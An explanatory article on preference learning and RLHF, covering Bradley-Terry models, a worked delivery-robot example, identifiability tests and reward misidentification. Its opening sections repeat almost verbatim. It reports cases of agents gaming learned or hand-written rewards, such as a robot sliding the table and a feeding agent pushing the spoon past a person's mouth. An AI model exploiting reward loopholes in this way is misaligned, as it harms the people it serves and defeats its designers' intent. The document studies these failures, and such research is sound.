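# Choosing which trajectories and scenarios to show human raters in preference learning

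## How a comparison between two behaviours teaches a reward function

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make between examples of behaviour. A person watches two runs of a robot, or reads two answers from a chatbot, and says which is better. A program uses many such choices to fit a reward function, which gives every behaviour a score, and then trains or plans with that score as its goal. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the system being trained is a reinforcement learner, which improves by trial and error towards higher reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. It later became a standard stage in training large language models.

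People turned to comparisons because hand-written reward functions and demonstrations both have drawbacks. A hand-written reward function can leave loopholes. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) cites a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block along a table but learned to slide the table instead, and a simulated car that was rewarded for speed and learned to spin in circles. Demonstrating the right behaviour means steering a machine with many joints through a clumsy interface, and people do not always want what they demonstrate. For example, they prefer an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they do.

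Picking the better of two runs is far easier, but each answer carries at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, so a system may need thousands of answers. What each answer reveals depends on which two behaviours the person saw. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) argued for letting the system pick its own questions, partly because the reward function it learns depends strongly on the environments and behaviours that came up during training.

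### The learning loop

A trajectory is the record of one run: a sequence of states (where the robot is, say) and the actions it took in them. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, which an interface can play as a clip. The person who compares is the rater, and one comparison put to the rater is a query. Most methods go round the same loop:

1. Produce some behaviours, by running the current agent, by planning, or by taking recorded runs off the shelf.
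2. Choose a pair of them to show.
3. Ask the rater which is better.
4. Update the reward model, the fitted function that predicts how good a behaviour is.
5. Train an agent, or plan a route, to score well on the updated reward model, and go back to the first step.

Systems differ in how much these steps overlap. A robot learning one person's preferences may update its estimate after every answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran all the steps at the same time, with raters judging clips of one to two seconds while the agent continued training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline for language models, in which developers first collect comparisons and fit the reward model, then train the language model against it.

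### A delivery robot and its reward

In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) test their method on a robot that delivers food across a street network. Several routes lead to the customer, and they differ in length and terrain. The robot has to show pairs of routes to learn how much its user minds a longer trip, a stretch of grass or a stretch of asphalt road.

To make that learnable, the designers pick features, which are measurements of a trajectory that might matter to the rater. Write Φ(ξ) for the list of feature values of a trajectory ξ (in many systems each value is a sum over the steps of the run). A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

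R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ)

Learning the reward then comes down to learning the weights w. In their user study Tung and colleagues asked participants to favour routes that avoid asphalt, and wrote this down as a reward with a weight of −1 on path length, −2 on distance over grass and −5 on distance over asphalt. Two further surfaces, paving and concrete, had weights of only −0.1, and the example is simpler without them. Here are three routes, with invented distances:

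| Route | Length (km) | On grass (km) | On asphalt (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, across the park | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, along the road | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C, paved detour | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

With weights (−1, −2, −5), route A scores −1.0 − 0.8 = −1.8 and route B scores −0.9 − 2.0 = −2.9, so this user would rather the robot cut across the park. For a user who minds grass more than asphalt, with weights (−1, −5, −2), A scores −3.0 and B scores −1.7, so that user would send the robot along the road.

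### Turning an answer into a belief

Real raters are not perfectly consistent, so the reward model needs a rule for how likely each answer is. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. The probability that the rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

The chance that a rater prefers one route to the other depends only on the gap between the two routes' scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. The higher-scoring route has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred when the gap is 1, and a 95 per cent chance when it is 3. Elo ratings in chess turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way.

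Suppose the robot knows that the rater has the reward function of one of the two users above, one averse to asphalt and one averse to grass, and thinks each equally likely. This probability distribution over reward functions is the robot's belief. The robot shows the rater routes A and B, and the rater picks A.

- If the rater is averse to asphalt, the gap R(A) − R(B) is 1.1, and the chance of this answer was 0.75.
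- If the rater is averse to grass, the gap is −1.3, and the chance was 0.21.
- Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching chance and rescales so that the total is 1. The asphalt-averse hypothesis gets 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the other 0.5 × 0.214 = 0.107. After rescaling, the first stands at 78 per cent.

If the rater had picked B, the same calculation would have put the probability of the asphalt-averse hypothesis at 24 per cent. A rater who is averse to asphalt picks B a quarter of the time. When that happens, the probability moves in the wrong direction, but later answers can correct it.

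The second query compares the paved detour C with the road B, and the rater picks C. This was the more likely answer under both hypotheses, with a chance of 0.80 under one (a reward gap of 1.4) and 0.55 under the other (a gap of 0.2). The answer therefore raises the belief in the hypothesis with the larger gap only from 78 to 84 per cent.

A working system considers every weight vector up to some maximum length, rather than just two hypotheses. The resulting belief has no simple formula, so the system represents it with a sample of weight vectors in which more probable ones appear more often. Tung and colleagues start by treating all weight vectors within the limit as equally likely. Palan and colleagues start from a few demonstrations by the user, on the grounds that comparisons are slow to find the rough region where the true weights lie but good at refining the estimate once it is close.

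### What the answer depends on

With a linear reward the gap between two scores simplifies:

R(A) − R(B) = w·Φ(A) − w·Φ(B) = w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) = w·ψ

Here ψ is the feature difference, the features of the first trajectory minus those of the second. For routes A and B it is (0.1, 0.4, −0.4), since A is 0.1 km longer than B and has 0.4 km more grass and 0.4 km less asphalt. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, note that ψ is enough to characterise what can be learned from a query. Both the Bradley-Terry probability and the update depend on the two trajectories only through ψ.

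Anything the two routes have in common drops out of ψ. Adding the same kilometre of paved street to both A and B gives the rater two quite different journeys to compare, but ψ does not change, so under this model the question is the same. Two fully paved routes of 1.5 and 1.2 km differ only in length, so ψ = (0.3, 0, 0). Both hypotheses put the same weight on length, so both give the longer route a 43 per cent chance of being chosen, and the belief does not change whichever route the rater picks.

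A rater who never errs picks A whenever w·ψ is positive and B whenever it is negative. Every possible set of weights is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The points where w·ψ = 0 form a plane through the origin, at right angles to ψ, and the rater's answer shows which side of it the true weights lie on. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, base their weight-fitting procedure on this geometry, in which each query defines a plane and each answer rules out the weights on one side of it.

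For routes A and B, the cut can be stated in terms of penalties per kilometre, which are the sizes of the negative weights. A rater who picks A is saying that the asphalt penalty exceeds the grass penalty by more than a quarter of the length penalty, which rules out the grass-averse user. A rater who picks C over B is saying that the asphalt penalty is more than one and a half times the length penalty. After several answers, the weights still possible are those in the overlap of all the kept halves, which Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, call the feasible set. This set is always convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. A single mistaken answer permanently removes the true weights from it, which is a practical argument for the probabilistic version.

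If we assume the user chooses without error, the preference for C over B did not help separate the two hypotheses, because both users rank C first. Under Bradley-Terry, the same preference shifted the belief by six points. Bradley-Terry assumes that people err more often when two options are close, so the user with the wider gap between C and B is slightly more likely to choose C. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* states the general point that errorless comparisons reveal only the order of trajectories, while comparisons with this kind of noise also reveal how large the differences are.

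## How a comparison between two behaviours teaches a reward function

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make between examples of behaviour. A person watches two runs of a robot, or reads two answers from a chatbot, and says which is better. A program uses many such choices to fit a reward function, which gives every behaviour a score, and then trains or plans with that score as its goal. When the system being trained learns by trial and error to earn higher reward, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. RLHF later became a standard stage in training large language models.

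People turned to comparisons because writing a reward function by hand and demonstrating the right behaviour are both difficult. A hand-written reward function can leave loopholes. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block along a table but learned to slide the table instead, and a simulated car that was rewarded for speed and learned to spin in circles. Demonstrating the right behaviour means steering a machine with many joints through a clumsy interface. People also do not always want what they demonstrate; for example, they prefer an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they do.

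Picking the better of two runs is far easier, but as Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, each answer carries at most one bit of information. A system may therefore need thousands of answers. What each answer is about also depends on which two behaviours the person saw. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) argued for letting the system pick its own questions partly because the reward function it learns depends strongly on the environments and behaviours that came up during training.

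### The learning loop

A trajectory is the record of one run: a sequence of states (where the robot is, say) and the actions it took in them. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, which an interface can play as a clip. The person who compares is the rater, and one comparison put to the rater is a query. Most methods go round the same loop:

1. Produce some behaviours, by running the current agent, by planning, or by taking recorded runs off the shelf.
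2. Choose a pair of them to show.
3. Ask the rater which is better.
4. Update the reward model, the fitted function that predicts how good a behaviour is.
5. Train an agent, or plan a route, to score well on the updated reward model, and go back to the first step.

Systems differ in how closely they interleave collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model and training the agent. A robot learning one person's preferences may update its estimate of them after every answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran all three processes at the same time, with raters judging clips of one to two seconds while the agent continued training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline for language models, in which developers first collect comparisons and fit the reward model, then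 train the language model against it.

### A delivery robot and its reward

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on a robot that delivers food across a street network. Several routes lead to the same customer, and they differ in length and in the ground they cross. The robot has to learn how much its user minds a longer trip, grass or asphalt road, and it does this by showing the user pairs of routes.

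To make that learnable, the designers pick features, which are measurements of a trajectory that might matter to the rater. Write Φ(ξ) for the list of feature values of a trajectory ξ (in many systems each value is a sum over the steps of the run). A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ)

Learning the reward then comes down to learning the weights w. In their user study Tung and colleagues asked participants to favour routes that avoid asphalt, and wrote this down as a reward with a weight of −1 on path length, −2 on distance over grass and −5 on distance over asphalt. Two further surfaces, paving and concrete, had weights of only −0.1, and the example is simpler without them. Here are three routes, with invented distances:

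| Route | Length (km) | On grass (km) | On asphalt (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, across the park | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, along the road | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C, paved detour | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

With weights (−1, −2, −5), route A scores −1.0 − 0.8 = −1.8 and route B scores −0.9 − 2.0 = −2.9, so this user would rather the robot cut across the park than follow the road. A user who minds grass more than asphalt, with weights (−1, −5, −2), scores A at −3.0 and B at −1.7, and so prefers the road.

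### Turning an answer into a belief

Real raters are not perfectly consistent, so the reward model needs a rule for how likely each answer is. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from the authors of a 1952 paper. The probability that the rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one route to the other depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of zero gives each route a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring route 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Elo ratings in chess turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way.

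Suppose the robot has narrowed the possibilities to the two users above, one averse to asphalt and one averse to grass, and gives each a probability of one half. This probability distribution over reward functions is called its belief. The robot shows the rater routes A and B, and the rater picks A.

- If the rater is averse to asphalt, the gap R(A) − R(B) is 1.1, and the chance of this answer was 0.75.
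- If the rater is averse to grass, the gap is −1.3, and the chance was 0.21.
- Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching chance and rescales so that the total is 1. The asphalt-averse hypothesis gets 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the other gets 0.5 × 0.214 = 0.107. After rescaling, the first stands at 78 per cent.

If the rater had picked B, the same calculation would have put the probability of the asphalt-averse hypothesis at 24 per cent. A rater who is averse to asphalt gives that answer a quarter of the time. When that happens, the probability moves in the wrong direction, but later answers can correct it.

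The second query compares the paved detour C with the road B, and the rater picks C. This was the more likely answer under both hypotheses, with a chance of 0.80 under one (a reward gap of 1.4) and 0.55 under the other (a gap of 0.2). The answer therefore raises the belief in the former only from 78 to 84 per cent.

A working system considers every weight vector up to some maximum length, not just two. The resulting belief has no simple formula, so the system represents it with a sample of weight vectors in which more probable ones appear more often. Tung and colleagues start from a uniform belief, which favours no weights over any others. Palan and colleagues start from demonstrations by the user, arguing that comparisons are slow to find the rough region where the true weights lie but good at refining an estimate that is already close.

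### What the answer depends on

With a linear reward the gap between two scores simplifies:

R(A) − R(B) = w·Φ(A) − w·Φ(B) = w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) = w·ψ

Here ψ is the feature difference, the features of the first trajectory minus those of the second. For routes A and B it is (0.1, 0.4, −0.4), which means that A is 0.1 km longer than B, with 0.4 km more grass and 0.4 km less asphalt. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, note that ψ is enough to characterise what can be learned from a query. The Bradley-Terry probability depends on the two trajectories only through ψ, so the update does too.

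Anything the two routes have in common cancels out of ψ. Adding the same kilometre of paved street to both A and B gives the rater two rather different journeys to look at, but under this model the question is the same. Two fully paved routes of 1.5 and 1.2 km give ψ = (0.3, 0, 0). Both hypotheses put the same weight on length, so both give the longer route a 43 per cent chance of being chosen, and the belief does not change whichever route the rater picks.

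In the clearest case, the rater never errs, and picks A whenever w·ψ is positive and B whenever it is negative. Every possible set of weights is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The points where w·ψ = 0 form a flat plane through the origin, at right angles to ψ, and the robot learns from the answer which side of the plane the true weights lie on. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, base their weight-fitting procedure on this geometry, using each answer to rule out the weights on one side of the query's plane.

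The size of each negative weight is a penalty per kilometre. If a rater picks route A over route B, the asphalt penalty must exceed the grass penalty by more than a quarter of the length penalty, which rules out the grass-averse user. Picking C over B means that the asphalt penalty is more than one and a half times the length penalty. After several answers, the remaining weights are those in the overlap of all the kept halves, which Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues call the feasible set in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021). This set is always convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. However, a single mistaken answer permanently removes the true weights, which is a practical argument for the probabilistic version.

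When we treated the choice as errorless, the preference for C over B did not separate the two hypotheses, because both users would rather have C. Under Bradley-Terry, it shifted the belief by six points, because the model assumes that people err more often when two options are close in reward. The answer was therefore more likely to come from the user with the wider gap between C and B. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows more generally that errorless comparisons reveal only the order of trajectories, while answers with this kind of noise also reveal how large the differences in reward are.

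### How far to trust the model of the rater

That extra information is only as reliable as the assumption about the rater's noise. Many versions of the formula multiply the gap by a number β, which represents the rater's reliability. When β is zero the answers are random, and as it grows they approach the errorless case. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so researchers commonly limit the length of w to 1 and set β separately. The weights in the worked example have a length of about 5.5. If they were shrunk to length 1 and β stayed at 1, the first answer would raise the probability of the asphalt-averse hypothesis to 56 per cent instead of 78. The robot can't work out β from the answers alone. Kaufmann and colleagues report that estimating it requires a calibration task in which the true reward is already known.

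The Bradley-Terry model may also misdescribe how raters make mistakes. It makes mistakes extremely rare when the gap is wide, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. Wilde and colleagues list other ways in which users depart from the model: they may weigh features the robot does not measure, or have preferences that no linear formula fits. Raters may also pay attention to some features and not others, so *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) replaces the single β with a separate value for each feature in each query. This lets the robot allow for a rater who is watching the terrain and ignoring the distance.

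A more basic objection is that raters may not judge trajectories by adding up the reward along each one, as the standard model assumes. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work by W. Bradley Knox and co-authors, who found cases where comparisons of summed reward cannot identify the reward function. Knox and co-authors proposed that raters judge instead by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. Regret solves the identification problem in theory, but computing it requires knowing the best behaviour, which preference learning is meant to find.

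### When nobody has written down the features

Features such as length, grass and asphalt are easy to list, but no such list exists for a backflip or a good answer to a medical question, so the reward model is usually a neural network. In simulated control, the network takes in the state at each step, often with the action, and outputs a reward. A segment's score is the sum of these rewards, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses the scores of two segments to predict the probability that a rater will choose each one. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

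For language models, the behaviour is a response to a prompt. Engineers replace the final output layer of a trained language model with one that produces a single number, the reward. Liu and colleagues show that this is close to the linear case. The model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta). If those numbers stay fixed, fitting the reward is a logistic regression on feature differences, the same calculation as for the delivery robot but with thousands of features instead of three. In practice, engineers usually train the whole network, so the features change as the answers come in, and a query no longer corresponds to one fixed plane.

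A Gaussian belief over a neural network's parameters is also harder to store, because it needs an entry for every pair of parameters, or a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. The common substitute is an ensemble, in which several reward models are trained separately and the spread of their predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik instead restrict the belief to a small number of directions in which the parameters may vary. They revise it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a method from navigation and signal processing that updates an estimate and its uncertainty together. The system can then sample as many plausible reward models as it needs from that belief, without training each one.

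### Where the candidate pairs come from

Even 1,000 trajectories make 499,500 pairs, far more than anyone will label. There are four main ways to fill the candidate pool, the set from which a system picks its next query. The system can use a fixed set of trajectories generated beforehand, or the replay buffer, which stores a reinforcement learner's past experience as it trains. It can synthesise new trajectories to ask about. Or it can change the environment, for instance by replacing grass with gravel on the delivery robot's map, and compare the resulting routes.

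## Checking what the available comparisons cannot reveal

Shared features cancel out of ψ, so if both routes in every pair have the same amount of grass, the robot cannot learn the weight on grass, however many answers it collects. If two features always change together, the answers determine only one combination of their weights, not each weight separately. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would narrow it down to a single value. Designers can check whether the weights are identifiable before they ask a rater anything, because the check uses only the feature differences in the candidate pool.

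### Two users who give the same answers

Suppose the delivery robot works in a town where every detour around a stretch of asphalt crosses an equal length of grass. The pool holds three pairs of routes, each with one through a park and one along a road. One possible user has the weights (−1, −2, −5) on length, grass and asphalt, as in the user study by Tung and colleagues. Another has the weights (−1, 0, −3) and so does not mind grass. The table gives the feature differences in kilometres (park route minus road route) and the reward gap for each user.

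| Pair | Length | Grass | Asphalt | Gap with (−1, −2, −5) | Gap with (−1, 0, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 − 6 + 15 = 12 | 3 − 0 + 9 = 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 − 2 + 5 = 0 | −3 − 0 + 3 = 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | −1 | −6 − 2 + 5 = −3 | −6 − 0 + 3 = −3 |

Both users almost always choose the park in pair 1, pick at random in pair 2, and choose the road 95 per cent of the time in pair 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, any sequence of answers is equally likely to come from either user, so a robot that initially assigns the two users equal probability will still do so after a million answers.

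Swapping a kilometre of asphalt for a kilometre of grass is worth 3 points to both users, since 5 − 2 = 3 and 3 − 0 = 3. The robot can learn this difference between the two penalties from the answers, but not the size of either penalty.

This does no harm until the robot moves to a new town and must choose between a 10 km route with 3 km of grass and a fully paved 13 km route. With the first set of weights, the grass route scores −10 − 6 = −16 and the paved route −13, so the robot should take the paved route. With the second set, the grass route scores −10, so the robot should take that one instead. A reward model that predicts every answer in the old town as well as possible may therefore lead the robot to take the wrong route in the new one.

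Changing one road surface breaks the tie. Suppose the routes in pair 1 are 10 km long with 3 km of grass, and 13 km long with 3 km of asphalt. If the designers replace the asphalt with paving in the simulator, the feature difference becomes (−3, 3, 0), and the gaps become −3 for the first user and +3 for the second. One answer then moves the robot's belief from 50 per cent to 95 per cent. Tung and colleagues' method searches for such changes automatically.

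### The rank test

To find such ties in a larger pool, stack the feature differences in a matrix Ψ, with one row per pair and one column per feature. If raters answered every pair many times, the share of answers for each route would give the choice probability, and the Bradley-Terry formula run backwards would give the gap. The weights then have to satisfy

Ψw = the list of gaps

This has exactly one solution when the rank of Ψ equals the number of features. The rank is the number of rows left after discarding every row that some combination of the others can reproduce. The pool above has three features but a rank of 2, so the comparisons cannot reveal differences in the weights along one direction. That direction is (0, 1, 1), because multiplying any row by it gives zero. Adding twice this vector to (−1, −2, −5) gives (−1, 0, −3), the second user's weights. More detours that trade asphalt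 for grass would add rows to the matrix without raising its rank. A feature that never differs within a pair produces a column of zeros, which also keeps the rank below the number of features.

The matrix does not need a row for every pair. With 1,000 trajectories, it is enough to subtract one trajectory's features from those of each of the other 999, because the difference for any other pair is one of these rows minus another.

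To check whether partly determined weights are good enough for a new town, we can add the feature differences between its routes to the test as extra rows. If the rank stays the same, every weight vector that fits the old answers ranks the new routes identically, so the remaining ambiguity cannot cause a mistake there. In the example, the row (−3, 3, 0) raises the rank from 2 to 3, so weight vectors that fit the old answers may rank the new routes differently.

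The test assumes unlimited answers from a rater whose noise follows the formula, so a few answers may not determine the weights even when the pool passes. If the rater makes no errors, even a full-rank pool leaves a set of feasible weight vectors rather than a single one.

### Features that are nearly tied

Two features in a real pool will seldom match perfectly, so the rank alone can be falsely reassuring. The singular values of Ψ are more informative because they measure how much the pool varies along a set of perpendicular directions in the space of weights. A value of zero marks an invisible direction. For the three pairs above, the singular values are 7.3, 4.7 and 0.

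Suppose the designers add a copy of pair 2 in which paving replaces 100 metres of the asphalt. The rank is now 3, but the smallest singular value is only about 0.06. The new pair has a gap of −0.5 for the first user and −0.3 for the second, so they choose the park 38 and 43 per cent of the time. Telling them apart with 95 per cent confidence would take about 600 answers to this query. Adding the fully repaved version of pair 1 instead raises the smallest singular value to 1.8, and one answer does the job. (The features need comparable scales before anyone reads much into these numbers, because switching one column from kilometres to metres multiplies it by 1,000.)

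The same thing happens with language models. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) analyses a case based on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot responses. Each response has two qualities, such as truthfulness and how well it follows instructions, and the reward is a weighted average of the two. If one response is better on both, the rater prefers it whatever the weighting, so only pairs in which the qualities conflict can reveal the weighting. For normally distributed qualities with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

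1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

With no correlation, half of all pairs are useful. At a correlation of 0.9, only 14 per cent are, and the estimate of the weighting becomes noisier and more sensitive to outliers. At 0.99, under 5 per cent are useful, so a developer who samples pairs at random pays for about twenty labels to get one useful one.

### When the rater's noise is unknown too

The rank test assumes that the rater's noise is known. An unknown β already leaves the scale of the weights undetermined, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that the same happens when a model must learn a separate noise level for each response. It proposes adding information about single responses, measured against two fixed thresholds, which makes both the rewards and the noise levels identifiable.

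*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a more pessimistic result. Its raters may pay more attention to some pairs than to others, and they may have defaults, meaning a tendency to pick one of the options whatever its reward. If both attention and defaults can vary freely from pair to pair, then any reward function can fit the data perfectly with some choice of defaults. More answers, a bigger neural network or a Bayesian prior cannot fix this on their own. Few people would give a model that much freedom, but the reward inferred from the answers still depends partly on the assumptions about the rater. Designers have to justify those assumptions separately, however much they vary the routes.

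### Harmless ambiguity and ambiguity that changes decisions

Some reward functions differ only in scale and zero point. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of four states with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) or (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Subtracting 1 from each entry in the first list and dividing by 3 gives the second, and an agent would behave identically with either. The paper calls this representational unidentifiability. The kind that matters is experimental unidentifiability, in which the observations so far fit two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The tie between grass and asphalt is an example.

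*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* turns this into a general criterion, under which ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that use. It also derives what would remain ambiguous if raters had compared every possible pair of trajectories infinitely often, with Bradley-Terry noise. The remaining ambiguity depends on whether raters see complete runs or short segments.

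A reward function could give the delivery robot 5 extra points when it enters a park and remove 5 points when it leaves. Every complete route starts and ends outside the park, so the extra points cancel and comparing complete routes cannot reveal them. This ambiguity is harmless because the change is a simple case of potential shaping, a family of reward changes that never alters which behaviour is best. Comparing segments would remove the ambiguity anyway, because some segments end inside the park. If raters can compare segments of every length, the only rewards left undetermined are those for impossible transitions, such as driving through a wall.

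Ambiguity about impossible transitions is harmless until the robot is used somewhere they are possible. A more immediate problem is that even errorless comparisons reveal only an order. Suppose a user ranks a short bridge route first, a medium route second and a long detour third. If the bridge is closed half the time, and the robot must take the long detour when it is, choosing a route requires knowing whether the user prefers an even chance of the short route or the detour to a guaranteed medium route. The ranking doesn't settle that, but comparisons between gambles would. Those comparisons determine the reward up to scale, potential shaping and the values of unreachable transitions.

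### What behaviour in several environments can identify

There are stronger theorems about varying the environment, but they concern a different kind of data. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an expert act and infers the reward that the expert is pursuing. In general, it can't determine the reward by watching the expert in only one environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why by counting. With n states and k actions in each, the reward function has n × k unknown values. The expert's action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so observing them perfectly gives only n × (k − 1) independent facts, which leaves n unknowns free. For example, an expert who takes the park path may like the park or may like where the path leads, and we can't tell which from that choice alone.

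Watching the same expert in a second environment can distinguish between reward functions that explain the expert's behavior equally well in the first. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to an added constant, if the environments differ enough in where actions lead or in how much the expert discounts the future. They assume that the expert chooses better actions more often but sometimes takes every action, so the probabilities of those choices show how much better one action is than another.

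In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned "differ sufficiently" into a condition that a program can check. They combine the transition probabilities and discount factors of the two environments in a matrix, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when that matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In a grid of 100 squares, changing the chance of a random slip from 0.4 to 0.2 was enough to meet this condition. They also found that if part of the state evolves on its own, like the weather or a stock market, no number of experts makes the reward fully identifiable from behaviour.

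Restricting the reward to a few known features can make it identifiable in such cases. In a model of company investment with 400 states, the matrix had a rank of 552, but the test required 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, a modified test succeeded and they recovered the weights exactly. They also proved the counterpart of the new-town test described above. If observing an expert in a new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward, then any reward function that fits the earlier observations already produces the best behaviour there. In a grid with wind, observing four experts in different winds was enough for this, although the reward itself remained unidentified.

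A program that can choose the environments can learn an expert's reward quickly. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a binary search. In each state the expert can stay, or leave for a reference state whose reward is fixed at zero. The program adds a known bonus or penalty to the state's reward and watches what the expert does. If the expert stays, the unknown reward plus this adjustment is at least zero. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values for every state at once, so ten demonstrations narrow rewards between −1 and 1 down to within 0.001. The method requires that the program be free to invent any task and that the expert act perfectly in it. When somebody else chooses the tasks, Amin and colleagues can only bound the number of mistakes the program makes, and cannot guarantee that it identifies the reward.

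*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) presents a less idealised version of this idea, using mazes and simulated robots. An expert who always walks to the nearest goal in a maze doesn't reveal the other goals until the maze changes.

For comparisons, the number of environments matters less than whether any of them varies the feature in question, so these theorems do not show that two environments are enough. If every detour trades asphalt for an equal length of grass, the matrix still has rank 2, whether there are two towns or fifty. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) has a similar result for ordinary prediction problems: if a misleading feature behaves identically in every environment, no amount of data separates it from the features that matter.

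Comparisons can also succeed in a single environment where demonstrations fail, because a rater can judge a route that no expert would choose to take. The two kinds of data also differ in what carries over to a new environment. Suppose that turning onto a steep street sometimes ends in a skid. Watching drivers reveals at best how they value the turn on average, given the current odds of skidding. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that when rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, a change in the odds can leave the learned reward completely unconstrained for the affected actions. Raters who compare segments see whether the car skidded, so their answers can show how they value each outcome separately.

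### High accuracy and bad behaviour

A neural network has no fixed list of features, so nobody can run the rank test on it before training. The usual check, which tests whether the reward model predicts held-back comparisons, can miss the same gaps because those comparisons normally come from the same pool as the training comparisons. In the delivery town, the weights (−1, 0, −3) would do as well on this check as the true weights.

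In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how severe this problem can be in three simulated tasks: moving a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they took a trained expert and replaced between 0 and 100 per cent of its actions with random ones, which gave 324 trajectories of varying quality. A simulated rater that knew the true reward compared all 52,326 pairs. They trained a reward model on the rater's answers, trained an agent on that reward model, and compared the agent with one trained on the true reward.

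| Task | Accuracy on held-back pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Failed training could have produced the same success rates, but the bad agents had learned to score well on a reward model that was wrong. In all three tasks, it scored the bad agent above the good one. In the reaching task, the bad agent scored 45.0 and the good agent 3.4.

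The feeding task is the closest to the asphalt example. The true reward penalises the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Nearly all the trajectories approached the face from the front, where moving the spoon forwards always reduces that distance. The reward model learned to reward forward movement, so the agent pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Comparisons that included spoons behind the head would have distinguished a preference for forward movement from a preference for being close to the mouth.

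Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time:

- **Distractor features.** In the reaching task, the reward model received joint angles and speeds that play no part in the true reward. High speed happened to go with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the agent learned to spin its arm. Performance fell almost in a straight line as the researchers added more of these inputs, and improved drastically when they removed them all. Removing them also improved test accuracy a little, so the data did contain some evidence against the distractors, as in a near-tie.
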